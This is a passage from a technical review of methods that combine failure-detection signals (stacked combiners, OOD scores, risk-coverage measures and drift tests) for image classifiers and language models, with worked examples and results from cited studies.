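A combiner trained on the base model's training data would learn from few failures and unrealistically high confidence values. For example, a classifier that is right on 85% of new images may be right on 99% of its training images and far more confident about them. Detectors that need training, such as probes, cause the same problem if the combiner is trained on their scores for their own training examples. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using one part of the labelled answers to fit Mahalanobis distances and the other to fit the combiner.

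The most common combiner is logistic regression, with detector scores s_1 to s_k as inputs:

log-odds of failure = b_0 + b_1 s_1 + … + b_k s_k

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)).

Fitting means choosing the weights that minimise

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ Σ b_i²,

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the first sum runs over the labelled outputs. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters because detector scores overlap. If two detectors return almost the same number, weights of 51 and −50 may fit the record about as well as 0.5 and 0.5, but they turn a tiny disagreement between the detectors into a huge change in the score.

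A combiner also needs a rule for missing signals. In a pilot by Ferdous, the small model SmolVLM produced a readable confidence statement for only one of five questions, even with the best prompt.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) applied stacking to language models that moderate online content. Their combiner was a penalised linear model that took token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. On text posts, the combiner ranked errors better than any of three token-probability scores for all seven base models. The AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.935 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 0.905 to 0.906 for GPT-4o. On short videos, it rose noticeably for only three of nine models and fell from 0.752 to 0.683 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each video test set contained only 45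 errors, so some of these differences may be noise. Removing stated confidence from the combiner raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%.

Calibrated probabilities let an operator set the threshold by cost. Sending an output to a human reviewer pays off if

p × cost of an error > cost of a review.

In this study a review cost about 64% as much as an error, so reviewing a prediction was worthwhile only when p exceeded 0.64. For GPT-4o-mini on text posts, the combiner sent 148 of about 900 predictions to reviewers, while a threshold on the highest token probability sent 339. The published costs imply that both methods caught about 100 of the 150 errors. Bachar and colleagues put the total cost at $38 for the combiner and $138 for the threshold, but their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. Counting it once gives roughly $120 and $220, so the combiner was barely cheaper than accepting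 every prediction without review, which cost $127.

The failure rate in the training record also affects the combiner's probabilities. When failures are rare, researchers often discard some of the successes, as Bachar and colleagues did, so that the combiner doesn't learn to predict success every time. This inflates its estimates of the probability of failure. If failures make up half of the training record but 10% of outputs in use, the operator should subtract ln 9 ≈ 2.20 from the log-odds of failure. An estimate of 80% then becomes 31%. The correction assumes that failures and successes each produce the same signals in use as in the training record.

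Thresholds have the same problem when an operator moves them between tasks. In *HalluScan* (2026), language models gave false answers to 93% of scientific questions and 2.5% of common-sense ones. Thresholds tuned on tasks with many failures had an F1 score of about 0.06 on the common-sense questions, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.05. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are genuine and the share of failures that raise an alarm. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes that some methods may miss their target even without a shift, because their scores are sensitive to the choice of threshold.

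### Averages, regressions and trees

A trained weighted average is the simplest alternative to logistic regression. Each score gets a weight between 0 and 1, the weights add up to 1, and training finds the weights that rank the labelled outputs best. The scores must be on a common scale and point in the same direction. The result is not a probability of failure unless the operator calibrates it.

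A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the distance is above 2.5. The trees differ because each is trained on a random sample of the outputs, and each test is chosen from a random selection of the signals. Boosted trees also use many small trees, but add them one at a time, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

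Trees can represent rules that logistic regression can't. In a logistic regression, high confidence always offsets part of a large distance, but a tree can learn to predict failure whenever the distance is above 2.5, whatever the confidence. A tree can also fit chance patterns in a small training record. Trees treat all values beyond their last cut-off alike, so if the training record contained no distances above 3, an input with a distance of 20 gets the same score as one with a distance of 4.

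### A comparison on four language models

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) ran the broadest test of these combiners in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*. They used four language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and nine datasets: two each for mathematics, factual questions, programming and long descriptive texts, and one for reading comprehension. For the main test they merged the two programming datasets, which left 32 settings (4 models × 8 datasets).

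For short answers, the combiners received 19 scores. Six came from the token probabilities of a single answer, and most of the others measured agreement with ten more answers. The rest included P(True) and the model's stated confidence. For long texts, the researchers split each answer into about 32 factual claims and predicted whether each claim was right. They trained on 70% of each dataset, tested on the other 30%, and repeated this with 25 random splits. A language model graded the short answers and agreed with two human graders on 96% and 99% of a sample of 400.

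The best combiner had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings. The two exceptions, both by tiny margins, were a mathematics set with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a set of factual questions with GPT-4o-mini. For this count, the best combiner in each setting was chosen using the test results, which an operator can't do. The best single score was chosen the same way. The table instead shows how each combiner performed across all 32 settings, based on published figures rounded to two decimals.

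| Method | Average AUROC | Settings where it lost to the best single score | Average calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score, chosen in hindsight | 0.771 | | |
| Weighted average | 0.784 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.788 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Random forest | 0.794 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Boosted trees | 0.781 | 7 | 0.06 |

The average gain from stacking over the best single score is therefore only about 0.02. Stacking mostly protects against picking the wrong signal, since the best score differed from one setting to the next and an operator would have to know in advance which one to use. Using P(True) in every setting would have given an average AUROC of 0.70, and using stated confidence would have given 0.62.

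The choice of combiner had little effect on ranking but a large effect on calibration. The weighted average had a calibration error of 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the model answered correctly only 31% of the time. Logistic regression, which learns an intercept that can account for such a failure rate, had an error of 0.08. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the default because it did reasonably well on every kind of task and needed fewer examples than the tree-based combiners.

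Gains were much smaller when all signals came from the token probabilities of one answer. Combining the six token scores beat the best single one in only 11 of the 20 settings with short answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, the best token score had an AUROC of 0.542 and the combination 0.539. Combining only signals that need no token probabilities, mostly measures of agreement among answers, beat the best of those signals in 19 of the 20 settings. The six token scores summarize the same numbers in different ways, so combining them adds little information. Combining the agreement scores adds more, but they require ten extra answers per question.

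The researchers also trained combiners on one dataset and tested them on the other dataset from the same domain, such as a different set of mathematics problems. The best combiner beat the best single score in 23 of 28 such settings, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a combiner trained on the target dataset. The researchers did not test combiners on a new domain, such as factual questions after training on mathematics, or on answers from a new language model. They warn that performance might fall much further in those cases.

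### How many labelled failures a combiner needs

Chauhan and colleagues report gains from as few as 100 labelled answers. The weighted average usually stopped improving at 100 to 200 answers and logistic regression at 200 to 300, while trees needed 300 to 500. They note that *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* also found that linear combiners beat the best single method with 100 examples. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that training on 200 to 500 examples worked nearly as well as training on several thousand on most of their datasets.

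The number of failures in the training data matters more than the number of answers. GPT-4o got 60% of one mathematics set wrong, so 100 labelled answers contain about 60 failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6% of one set of factual questions wrong, so 100 labelled answers contain only about six failures for learning 19 weights.

Medical statisticians express this as events per variable, the number of cases of the rarer outcome divided by the number of inputs. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, simulated large patient groups from three real ones and trained five kinds of model on samples of increasing size. Logistic regression reached a stable AUROC at about 20 to 50 events per variable. At that ratio, a combiner with four signals needs 80 to 200 failures, or 800 to 2,000 labelled outputs if 10% are wrong.

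By this standard, 100 answers are far too few for 19 signals. The two results are easier to reconcile because many of the signals overlap and the penalty on large weights keeps the combiner from using them all independently. But the estimates for small samples are averages over 25 random splits, and an operator with only one sample could get a different result.

Random forests in the simulation performed much better on their training data than on new patients, often even with more than 200 events per variable. On new patients, they did about as well as logistic regression. This fits the table above, where forests have a slight lead on test data. A forest can combine the signals well, but its score on its own training data is almost no evidence that it does.

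Boosted trees have a similar weakness. *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) combined four signals, including the model's internal confidence and an object detector's check of where things are in the image. The researchers trained on 70% of 705 examples and restricted the size of the trees, but AUROC still fell from 0.77 in training to 0.67 in validation. They also used the validation set to choose the alarm threshold, so measuring how well that threshold performs requires a separate test set.

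### When another signal is redundant

A new signal, such as a self-report, helps a combiner only if it adds information that the other signals lack. For image classifiers, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) finds that most feature distances add little to the maximum softmax probability, even though that score reduces hundreds of features to one number. In one vision transformer, small changes in 767 of the 768 independent feature directions leave the score almost unchanged. The distances add little because most feature detectors measure how clearly an input belongs to one of the known classes, and the classifier's last layer has already extracted that information.

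Internal features may also be redundant at some points in a response and useful at others, most of all before the output contains an answer to assess. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its input through the same layers several times. Token probabilities and simple features of the question predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.681, internal features with 0.683, and both together with 0.734. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement from adding internal features ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero. But among responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens, internal features reached 0.758 and the other features 0.515.

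Several measures of uncertainty can fail in the same way. If a question has more than one valid answer, a model may give a different one each time, which raises semantic entropy even though none of the answers is wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes an ambiguous question for which a predictor trained on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error, while a model designed to separate ambiguity from error estimated a chance near zero. Across the models and datasets in the study, combining more uncertainty measures did not solve this problem, but adding a signal for ambiguity improved error prediction.

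Operators should also compare a trained combiner with an untrained one, such as an equal-weight sum, on fresh data to check whether training on labelled failures helped. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) computes a blur score, which measures how much blurring an image changes a vision-language model's answer. It standardises this score and other confidence scores, then adds them with equal weights. Maximum probability alone was best in 10 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and a sum that included the blur score was best in seven. One such sum also had the highest worst-case AUROC of any signal tested.

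### Joining output entropy with a correctness probe

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, combined two signals: semantic entropy from ten sampled answers, and a probe that uses the activations just before the answer begins to predict whether it will be correct. Semantic entropy cannot flag a wrong answer that a model repeats every time, and Qwen3 4B often gave the same answer to a TriviaQA question all ten times, whether right or wrong. The probe still gave these answers different scores, which marked many of the wrong ones as risky. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, a logistic regression on both signals reached an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.844 for entropy and 0.888 for the probe.

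The study covered four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and three question sets. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the models.

| Question set | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| MedicalQA (medical exams) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The combination beat the probe in all 12 pairings of model and question set, but it did worse than semantic entropy alone in seven. The largest loss was for Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, where entropy reached 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combination 0.628. The combiner could have stayed near 0.772 by giving the probe no weight.

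The training procedure probably explains some of this. Phillips and colleagues fitted the combiner on the same 700 questions they used to train the probe. A probe with thousands of inputs can fit 700 answers far better than it will predict new ones, so the combiner would give the probe too much weight. They acknowledge the problem but call the bias mild. Each test set has only 150 questions, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance, though the loss for Ministral is large.

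The probe helped more clearly when added to signals that take less compute. Adding it to the average token log-probability, which needs only one answer, raised the AUROC in 10 of 12 pairings. The probe was also more useful for systems that answer only when they are fairly sure. Adding it to semantic entropy improved a risk-coverage measure in 7 of 12 pairings. For Ministral on BioASQ, this measure improved even though the AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.791.

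### How an overweighted self-report silences an alarm

A combiner can also trust a model's stated confidence too much, even if the operator has kept all the datasets separate. Consider an invented combiner with two signals:

log-odds of failure = −1 + z + w(0.7 − r).

Here z is the input's feature distance in standard deviations above normal, r is the model's stated confidence in its answer, and w is the weight given to r. For example, an image from an unfamiliar scanner might have z = 3 and r = 95%.

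| Weight w | Log-odds of failure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 + 3 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | −1 + 3 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the combiner raises an alarm if w is 2 but not if w is 10, even though the distance is the same. At a stated confidence of 0.95, increasing w from 2 to 10 raises the distance needed for an alarm from 1.5 to 3.5.

A weight of 10 can be right for the combiner's training data. Suppose all the labelled images came from the usual scanner, and the model erred mainly on faint lesions, for which it stated lower confidence. The self-report would then separate right answers from wrong ones very well, and no image would have a large enough distance to show what happens when the model is confident about an unfamiliar image. A random forest would have the same problem, because it needs labelled examples with large distances to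 learn to raise an alarm at them.

The assumption that confidence will stay high on unfamiliar inputs is realistic. One model that Ferdous tested stated nearly the same confidence even when darkened photographs made most of its answers wrong. Chauhan and colleagues found that the value of a self-report can also vary greatly between tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86 on both sets of mathematics problems, the best of any single score, but 0.64 on SimpleQA, where the best agreement scores reached 0.82. A combiner trained on the mathematics problems would probably learn to give P(True) a large weight, and would still apply that weight to questions where P(True) predicts errors poorly.

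Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a combiner across tasks, using distances in a language model's activations and the probability of its answer. They trained it on all datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. Their measure is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting the worst answers first. On TruthfulQA, the combiner scored 0.353 after training on the same dataset and 0.122 after training on the others, while the answer's probability alone scored 0.277. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the combiner trained on other datasets scored 0.681, compared with 0.405 for the probability alone. A combiner trained on other tasks can therefore do much better or worse than the probability alone, and the operator needs some labelled failures from the new task to find out which.

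Logistic regression at least makes an excessive weight on stated confidence easy to find. Before using the combiner, an operator can enter the highest stated confidence and increase the distance until the alarm goes off. If the alarm goes off only at a distance far beyond any in the labelled record, no labelled data supports withholding it at the distances in between.

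## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes with one score

An operator can also make the opposite mistake of giving too much weight to a feature distance. The combiner then catches images from an unfamiliar scanner but flags fewer ordinary errors, such as a missed faint lesion, because the images in which they occur have normal-looking features. A benchmark that contains only one kind of failure will not reveal worse detection of the other.

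### How a gain can hide a loss

This example uses seven invented inputs. A high softmax confidence or a high familiarity score (a feature score scaled from 0 to 1) means the detector would let the answer through.

| Input | Softmax confidence | Familiarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, answered correctly | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Familiar, answered correctly | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Familiar, answered correctly | 0.70 | 0.60 |
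| Familiar, answered wrongly | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Familiar, answered wrongly | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| OOD | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| OOD | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The AUROC of each score depends on which groups we compare.

| Comparison | Softmax confidence | Familiarity score |
|---|---|---|
| OOD against all familiar inputs | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Wrong against correct answers | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All failures against correct answers | 0.92 | 0.75 |

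OOD benchmarks normally use the first comparison, where the familiarity score is perfect. But the familiarity score can't separate wrong answers from correct ones, and it does worse than softmax on failures overall. Softmax misranks four of the ten pairs in the first comparison, but three of those four pair an OOD input with a wrong answer. An operator wants an alarm for both, so their order doesn't matter.

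Which score is better also depends on the mix of failures. With these numbers, the familiarity score is better than softmax only when OOD inputs make up more than three-quarters of failures.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found the same conflict in real networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how well several scores separated its correct answers from its wrong ones and from its answers on nine sets of OOD images.

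| Score | AUROC, wrong answers | Average AUROC, OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 |
| GradNorm | 0.602 | 0.852 |

ViM and GradNorm each combine two measurements. ViM adds an energy score to the residual, which measures how far a feature vector lies outside the directions in which familiar images vary. GradNorm multiplies a softmax-based score by the overall size of the features. Both are much worse than softmax scores at detecting ordinary mistakes.

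Xia and Bouganis attribute the loss to how classifiers learn. Training fits the softmax output to the probability of each class on familiar data, so that output should be the best guide to whether an answer is right. Scores based on logits or features depart from that estimate. On a collection of nature photographs, energy was no better than softmax at separating OOD images from correct answers (0.941 against 0.942). It still did better on the usual OOD comparison, because its scores for wrong answers on familiar images were closer to its scores for correct ones.

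### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve measures both kinds of failure together. Coverage is the share of inputs whose answers the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are failures. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

In the invented example, accepting the two inputs with the highest softmax confidence gives a risk of 0. Accepting the two with the highest familiarity scores gives a risk of 1/2, because the model answers one of them incorrectly. Averaged over all seven steps, the risk is 0.29 for softmax and 0.40 for the familiarity score.

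Jaeger and colleagues recommended this measure and criticized OOD benchmarks for testing only new classes, since classifiers also fail on damaged images and new varieties of known classes. Their own comparison covered all three kinds of input. The table gives AURCs for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
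| Familiar | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| New varieties of known classes | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| Damaged images | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.452 | 0.470 |

The Mahalanobis distance was best on the new classes from CIFAR-10, but its AURC was about 50% higher than softmax's on familiar images and more than twice as high on new varieties. An OOD benchmark would have included only the last two rows. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no method that beat softmax on the whole range of failures. For the last two rows, they left out familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so those figures don't measure how well a score handles both kinds of failure in the same stream of inputs.

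*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, by Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger (2024), shows that AURC gives too much weight to failures near the top of the ranking. Such a failure raises the selective risk at almost every level of coverage, and raises it most when the system has accepted few answers. In a ranking of 1,000 answers, a failure in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as one in 500th place.

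Traub and colleagues therefore divide the number of accepted failures by the number of all inputs instead of accepted ones. The area under this new curve, AUGRC, is the average share of inputs that end in an undetected failure. It has a simple relation to AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²,

where acc is the share of inputs answered correctly and AUROC is the score's AUROC for failures. For the seven invented inputs, acc is 3/7, which gives 0.18 for softmax and 0.22 for the familiarity score. A failure in first place now counts only twice as much as one halfway down. AUGRC improves when the detector ranks failures better and when the classifier makes fewer of them. An OOD benchmark measures neither, since its result does not depend on whether any familiar answer is right.

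When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the change of measure altered the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score rose from eighth place to third. AURC had ranked it below a score based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off, even though DeepGamblers had the more accurate classifier and ranked errors better. The lower ranking was due to a few confident errors, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

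### Softmax with a correction for abnormal features

Xia and Bouganis designed a combiner, SIRC, that follows softmax confidence unless a feature score is abnormally low:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))).

S₁ is the softmax confidence, S₁max is its highest possible value (1 when S₁ is the maximum softmax probability), and S₂ is a feature score that is high for familiar inputs. A low C raises an alarm. The operator sets a to the mean of S₂ minus three standard deviations and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation, using only familiar data.

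Suppose two images both have a softmax confidence of 0.95, and the operator raises an alarm when C is below −0.2. The first image has an average feature score, so the exponential is exp(−3) = 0.05 and

C = −0.05 × 1.05 = −0.05.

The second image's feature score is six standard deviations below average. Its exponential is exp(3) = 20.1, so

C = −0.05 × 21.1 = −1.05.

The combiner flags only the second image. At the same threshold, it flags images with average feature scores if their confidence is below 0.81, so it still detects ordinary errors much as softmax does.

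In the ResNet-50 experiment, using SIRC to combine the maximum softmax probability with the residual raised the average AUROC for OOD images from 0.910 to 0.926. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers fell by less than 0.002 compared with softmax alone. On colonoscopy images, the residual did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.381, but SIRC still reached 0.955, close to the 0.958 of softmax alone. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepted 45% of these images at a threshold that kept 95% of correct answers, while energy alone accepted 14%.

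SIRC's advantage still depended on the mix of inputs. Softmax alone was best when ordinary errors accounted for nearly all the risk, and SIRC was better for most other mixes.

Because the formula multiplies its two parts, a very confident answer can cancel the effect of a low feature score. At a confidence of 0.9999, the feature score must be more than ten standard deviations below average to bring C under −0.2. At a confidence of exactly 1, C is 0 regardless of the feature score. This is a problem in practice because, as Jaeger and colleagues found, standard 32-bit arithmetic often rounds high softmax probabilities to 1, which erases the differences between them. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised softmax's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Operators should check the numerical precision before concluding that softmax needs to be combined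 with another score.

### Choosing the rule from the costs

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, started from the cost of each mistake and worked out which rule minimises the total. Let c_in be the cost of rejecting a familiar input and c_out the cost of accepting an OOD input. Accepting a wrong answer on a familiar input costs 1 − c_in − c_out. The best rule rejects an input x when

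(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p(x)) + c_out × P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in.

Here p(x) is the true probability of the most likely class for a familiar input. The density ratio P_out(x) / P_in(x) is how likely the OOD source is to produce this input, divided by how likely the familiar source is to produce it. The left side is the expected loss from accepting the input and the right side is the loss from rejecting it, both relative to how common such inputs are in familiar data.

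With c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.3, the rule gives an accepted error a weight of 0.6. If the density ratio is 0, the rule rejects inputs with p(x) below 0.83. If the ratio is 0.4, the second term alone is 0.12, which exceeds c_in, so the rule rejects the input even when p(x) is 1. SIRC would accept it, which is one reason Narasimhan and colleagues call SIRC suboptimal in general.

The same reasoning shows why softmax alone can fail. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of belonging to a class missing from the training data, a 9% chance of being a cat and a 1% chance of being a dog. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs divides all the probability between those two classes, so it assigns "cat" 90% confidence. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some such cases no softmax threshold gives the best decisions.

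The rule assumes that the operator knows the penalties, the true class probabilities and the density ratio. The ratio is the hardest to know because it depends on what the OOD inputs will look like. Narasimhan and colleagues' practical version uses the softmax probability for p(x) and replaces the ratio with 1/s, where s is an existing feature score. This substitution raises the expected penalty only slightly if both estimates are accurate, but a feature score in arbitrary units may be a poor estimate of a density ratio.

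Their results depended heavily on the feature score. The table gives areas under a weighted risk-coverage curve for an ImageNet classifier (lower is better). Half the test images were OOD, and accepting one carried three times the penalty of accepting an error. Feature size is the sum of the absolute activations.

| OOD images | Softmax | SIRC, residual | Cost rule, residual | Cost rule, feature size |
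|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The cost rule was the best method on five of eight OOD collections when it used the residual. When it used feature size, it had beaten softmax on every collection with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, but here it was worse than softmax on all eight, which an operator with only familiar data could not have predicted.

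Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can learn the best rule from familiar inputs alone. They also showed that the best rule's decision boundary is a straight line when the risk of error is plotted against the density ratio, and that SIRC's is not. Their alternative learns from familiar data plus an unlabelled mixture of familiar and OOD inputs, which an operator could collect during use.

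Narasimhan and colleagues tested a similar method. It often did best when the OOD inputs in the mixture came from the same source as those in the test. When the sources differed, the versions that used only familiar data often did better.

### Tests of both remedies since 2025

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested both remedies on streams that mixed familiar and OOD images. The table gives AURCs. SIRC and the cost rule both use the residual as their feature score.

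| Score | CIFAR-100, near OOD | CIFAR-100, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Energy | 0.206 | 0.346 | 0.356 | 0.214 |
| SIRC | 0.199 | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.103 |
| Cost rule | 0.199 | 0.357 | 0.245 | 0.103 |

SIRC and the cost rule did slightly better than softmax on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, where the classifier was a vision transformer, both did slightly worse than softmax, and energy did much worse. The cost rule's large gains on faces and places did not carry over to this classifier and these images.

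Some failures may also remain undetected however the scores are combined. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 critique of OOD methods, argue that hybrids of features and logits do not fix the mismatch between what these scores measure and whether an input is unfamiliar, and that larger models and more data do not fix it either. If an image of a new class has ordinary features and strong logits, both parts of the hybrid look normal.

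Li, Sha and colleagues propose keeping two scores separate and accepting an answer only if softmax confidence passes one threshold and an OOD score passes another. High confidence then can't cancel an OOD alarm, but the system can miss an input that is moderately suspicious by both scores, as can merging p-values by taking the smallest. With the costs in the earlier example, an input with a probability of 0.88 and a density ratio of 0.15 passes separate thresholds of 0.83 and 0.33. The cost rule rejects it because 0.072 + 0.045 is more than 0.1.

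On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance as a second score reduced the AURC from 0.241 to 0.226 on near OOD images and from 0.098 to 0.077 on far ones. But Li, Sha and colleagues computed these figures using the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test data at each level of coverage. The second threshold can always be set so that the second score has no effect, so the result can't be worse than with softmax alone.

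They also ran a fairer test, in which they chose thresholds using CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then applied those thresholds to CIFAR-100 images and handwritten digits. The second score was ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before it computes an OOD score. The table shows F1 for accepting correct answers.

| Scores used | Thresholds chosen beforehand | Best thresholds for the test data |
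|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.244 | 0.272 |
| ReAct | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| Both | 0.260 | 0.319 |

Using both scores improved the result by 0.011 over the better single score, while choosing the thresholds on the wrong kind of OOD data worsened it by 0.059. These figures come from one pairing of datasets, but they suggest that an operator may gain more from better thresholds than from a second score.

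Better training can help with both kinds of failure at once. Li, Sha and colleagues developed a training method, SURE+, that uses heavily altered copies of images and averages the network's weights over time. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax as the only score, it reduced the AURC from 0.202 to 0.173 on near OOD images and from 0.368 to 0.314 on far ones. Adding a second score to the ordinary classifier never brought the AURC on near images below 0.196, even with thresholds chosen on the test data.

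Some other training methods improve the detection of OOD images but worsen the detection of wrong answers. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *TrustLoRA* (2025), LogitNorm, which keeps the overall size of the logits fixed during training, raised the AUROC for OOD images from 0.862 to 0.945 but lowered it for wrong answers from 0.886 to 0.876. The paper's own method, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, reached 0.937 for OOD images and 0.914 for wrong answers. Its classifier was also more accurate (90.8% against 87.9%), so its detector had a smaller and different set of errors to find.

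## Combining signals over a batch to detect drift

The combiners described so far mostly score one input at a time. An operator can also combine signals over a window, such as the last 30 days of X-rays, to check the incoming data for drift, a distribution shift that develops over time. A test on a window can't show which outputs are wrong.

### Window size and delay

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test shows how detection improves with numbers. With n new images and m reference images, the gap between the two distributions is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

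1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m).

With 2,000 reference images, the limit is 0.14 for a window of 100 images and 0.05 for a window of 1,000. It never falls below 0.03 however large the window is, so at some point the operator gains more by enlarging the reference set than the window.

A longer window also reacts more slowly, because old images dilute the new ones. Suppose a hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays every 30 days replaces its scanner, and the new scanner's images differ from the reference by 0.2. In a 30-day window, the measured gap typically passes the limit after about eight days. A 10-day window has a higher limit, 0.08, but it fills with new images faster, so the gap passes the limit after about four days. If the new images differ by only 0.06, the 30-day window takes almost four weeks to detect the change, and the 10-day window will usually miss it.

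The best window length therefore depends on how many images arrive and which shifts matter. The monitoring pipeline in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built for models that use hospital records, uses a 14-day window, partly because patients stayed just under two weeks on average. Detecting subtle changes in the patient population can require far more data than a small hospital collects in that time. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a test that combined image features with model outputs detected a 40% increase in male patients when it was given 4,000 X-rays. When it was given 500, its p-value never fell below 0.1, whatever the size of the increase.

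### Tests on inputs and on predictions

Roschewitz and colleagues found in experiments that tests on predictions detect prevalence shift better than tests on internal features, which are mostly better at detecting changes in the images. Predictions discard much of the detail in an image, so tests on them are also less likely to flag harmless changes.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, compared two drift tests on two chest X-ray classifiers. They altered images in 30 ways, such as blurring, darkening or rotating them, and compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images. A test on features from the layer before the output raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, and a test on the logits for 52%. They then changed the features only in directions that have no effect on the last layer's output. The feature test detected all six of these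 changes and the logit test detected none. An alarm from the feature test alone is therefore weak evidence that the classifier's answers have changed.

Running both tests doesn't always help much. In the X-ray study with 4,000 images, the combined test was usually more sensitive than the test on image features alone, but the test on model outputs alone was nearly as sensitive. Sensitivity also varied by patient group. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected increases in inpatients or patients over 65 only when they reached 30%.

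### Pairs of tests on tabular data

In an early systematic comparison of combined tests, *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) trained random forests on 21 datasets of tabular data rather than images and simulated ten types of shift. They compared two ways of combining signals. In the first, they ran a prediction test and an input test separately and applied a Bonferroni correction to the p-values. In the second, they trained a domain classifier on the original inputs plus the random forest's predictions.

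The table shows how often each method detected some of the shifts, using 1,000 samples. The last row gives accuracy over all ten shifts and an unshifted case. The input test runs a KS test on each input column, and the pair combines the input test with the prediction test.

| Shift | Prediction test | Input test | Domain classifier | Domain classifier with predictions | Pair of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
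| Part of the largest class removed | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Slight random noise | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial changes (boundary attack) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
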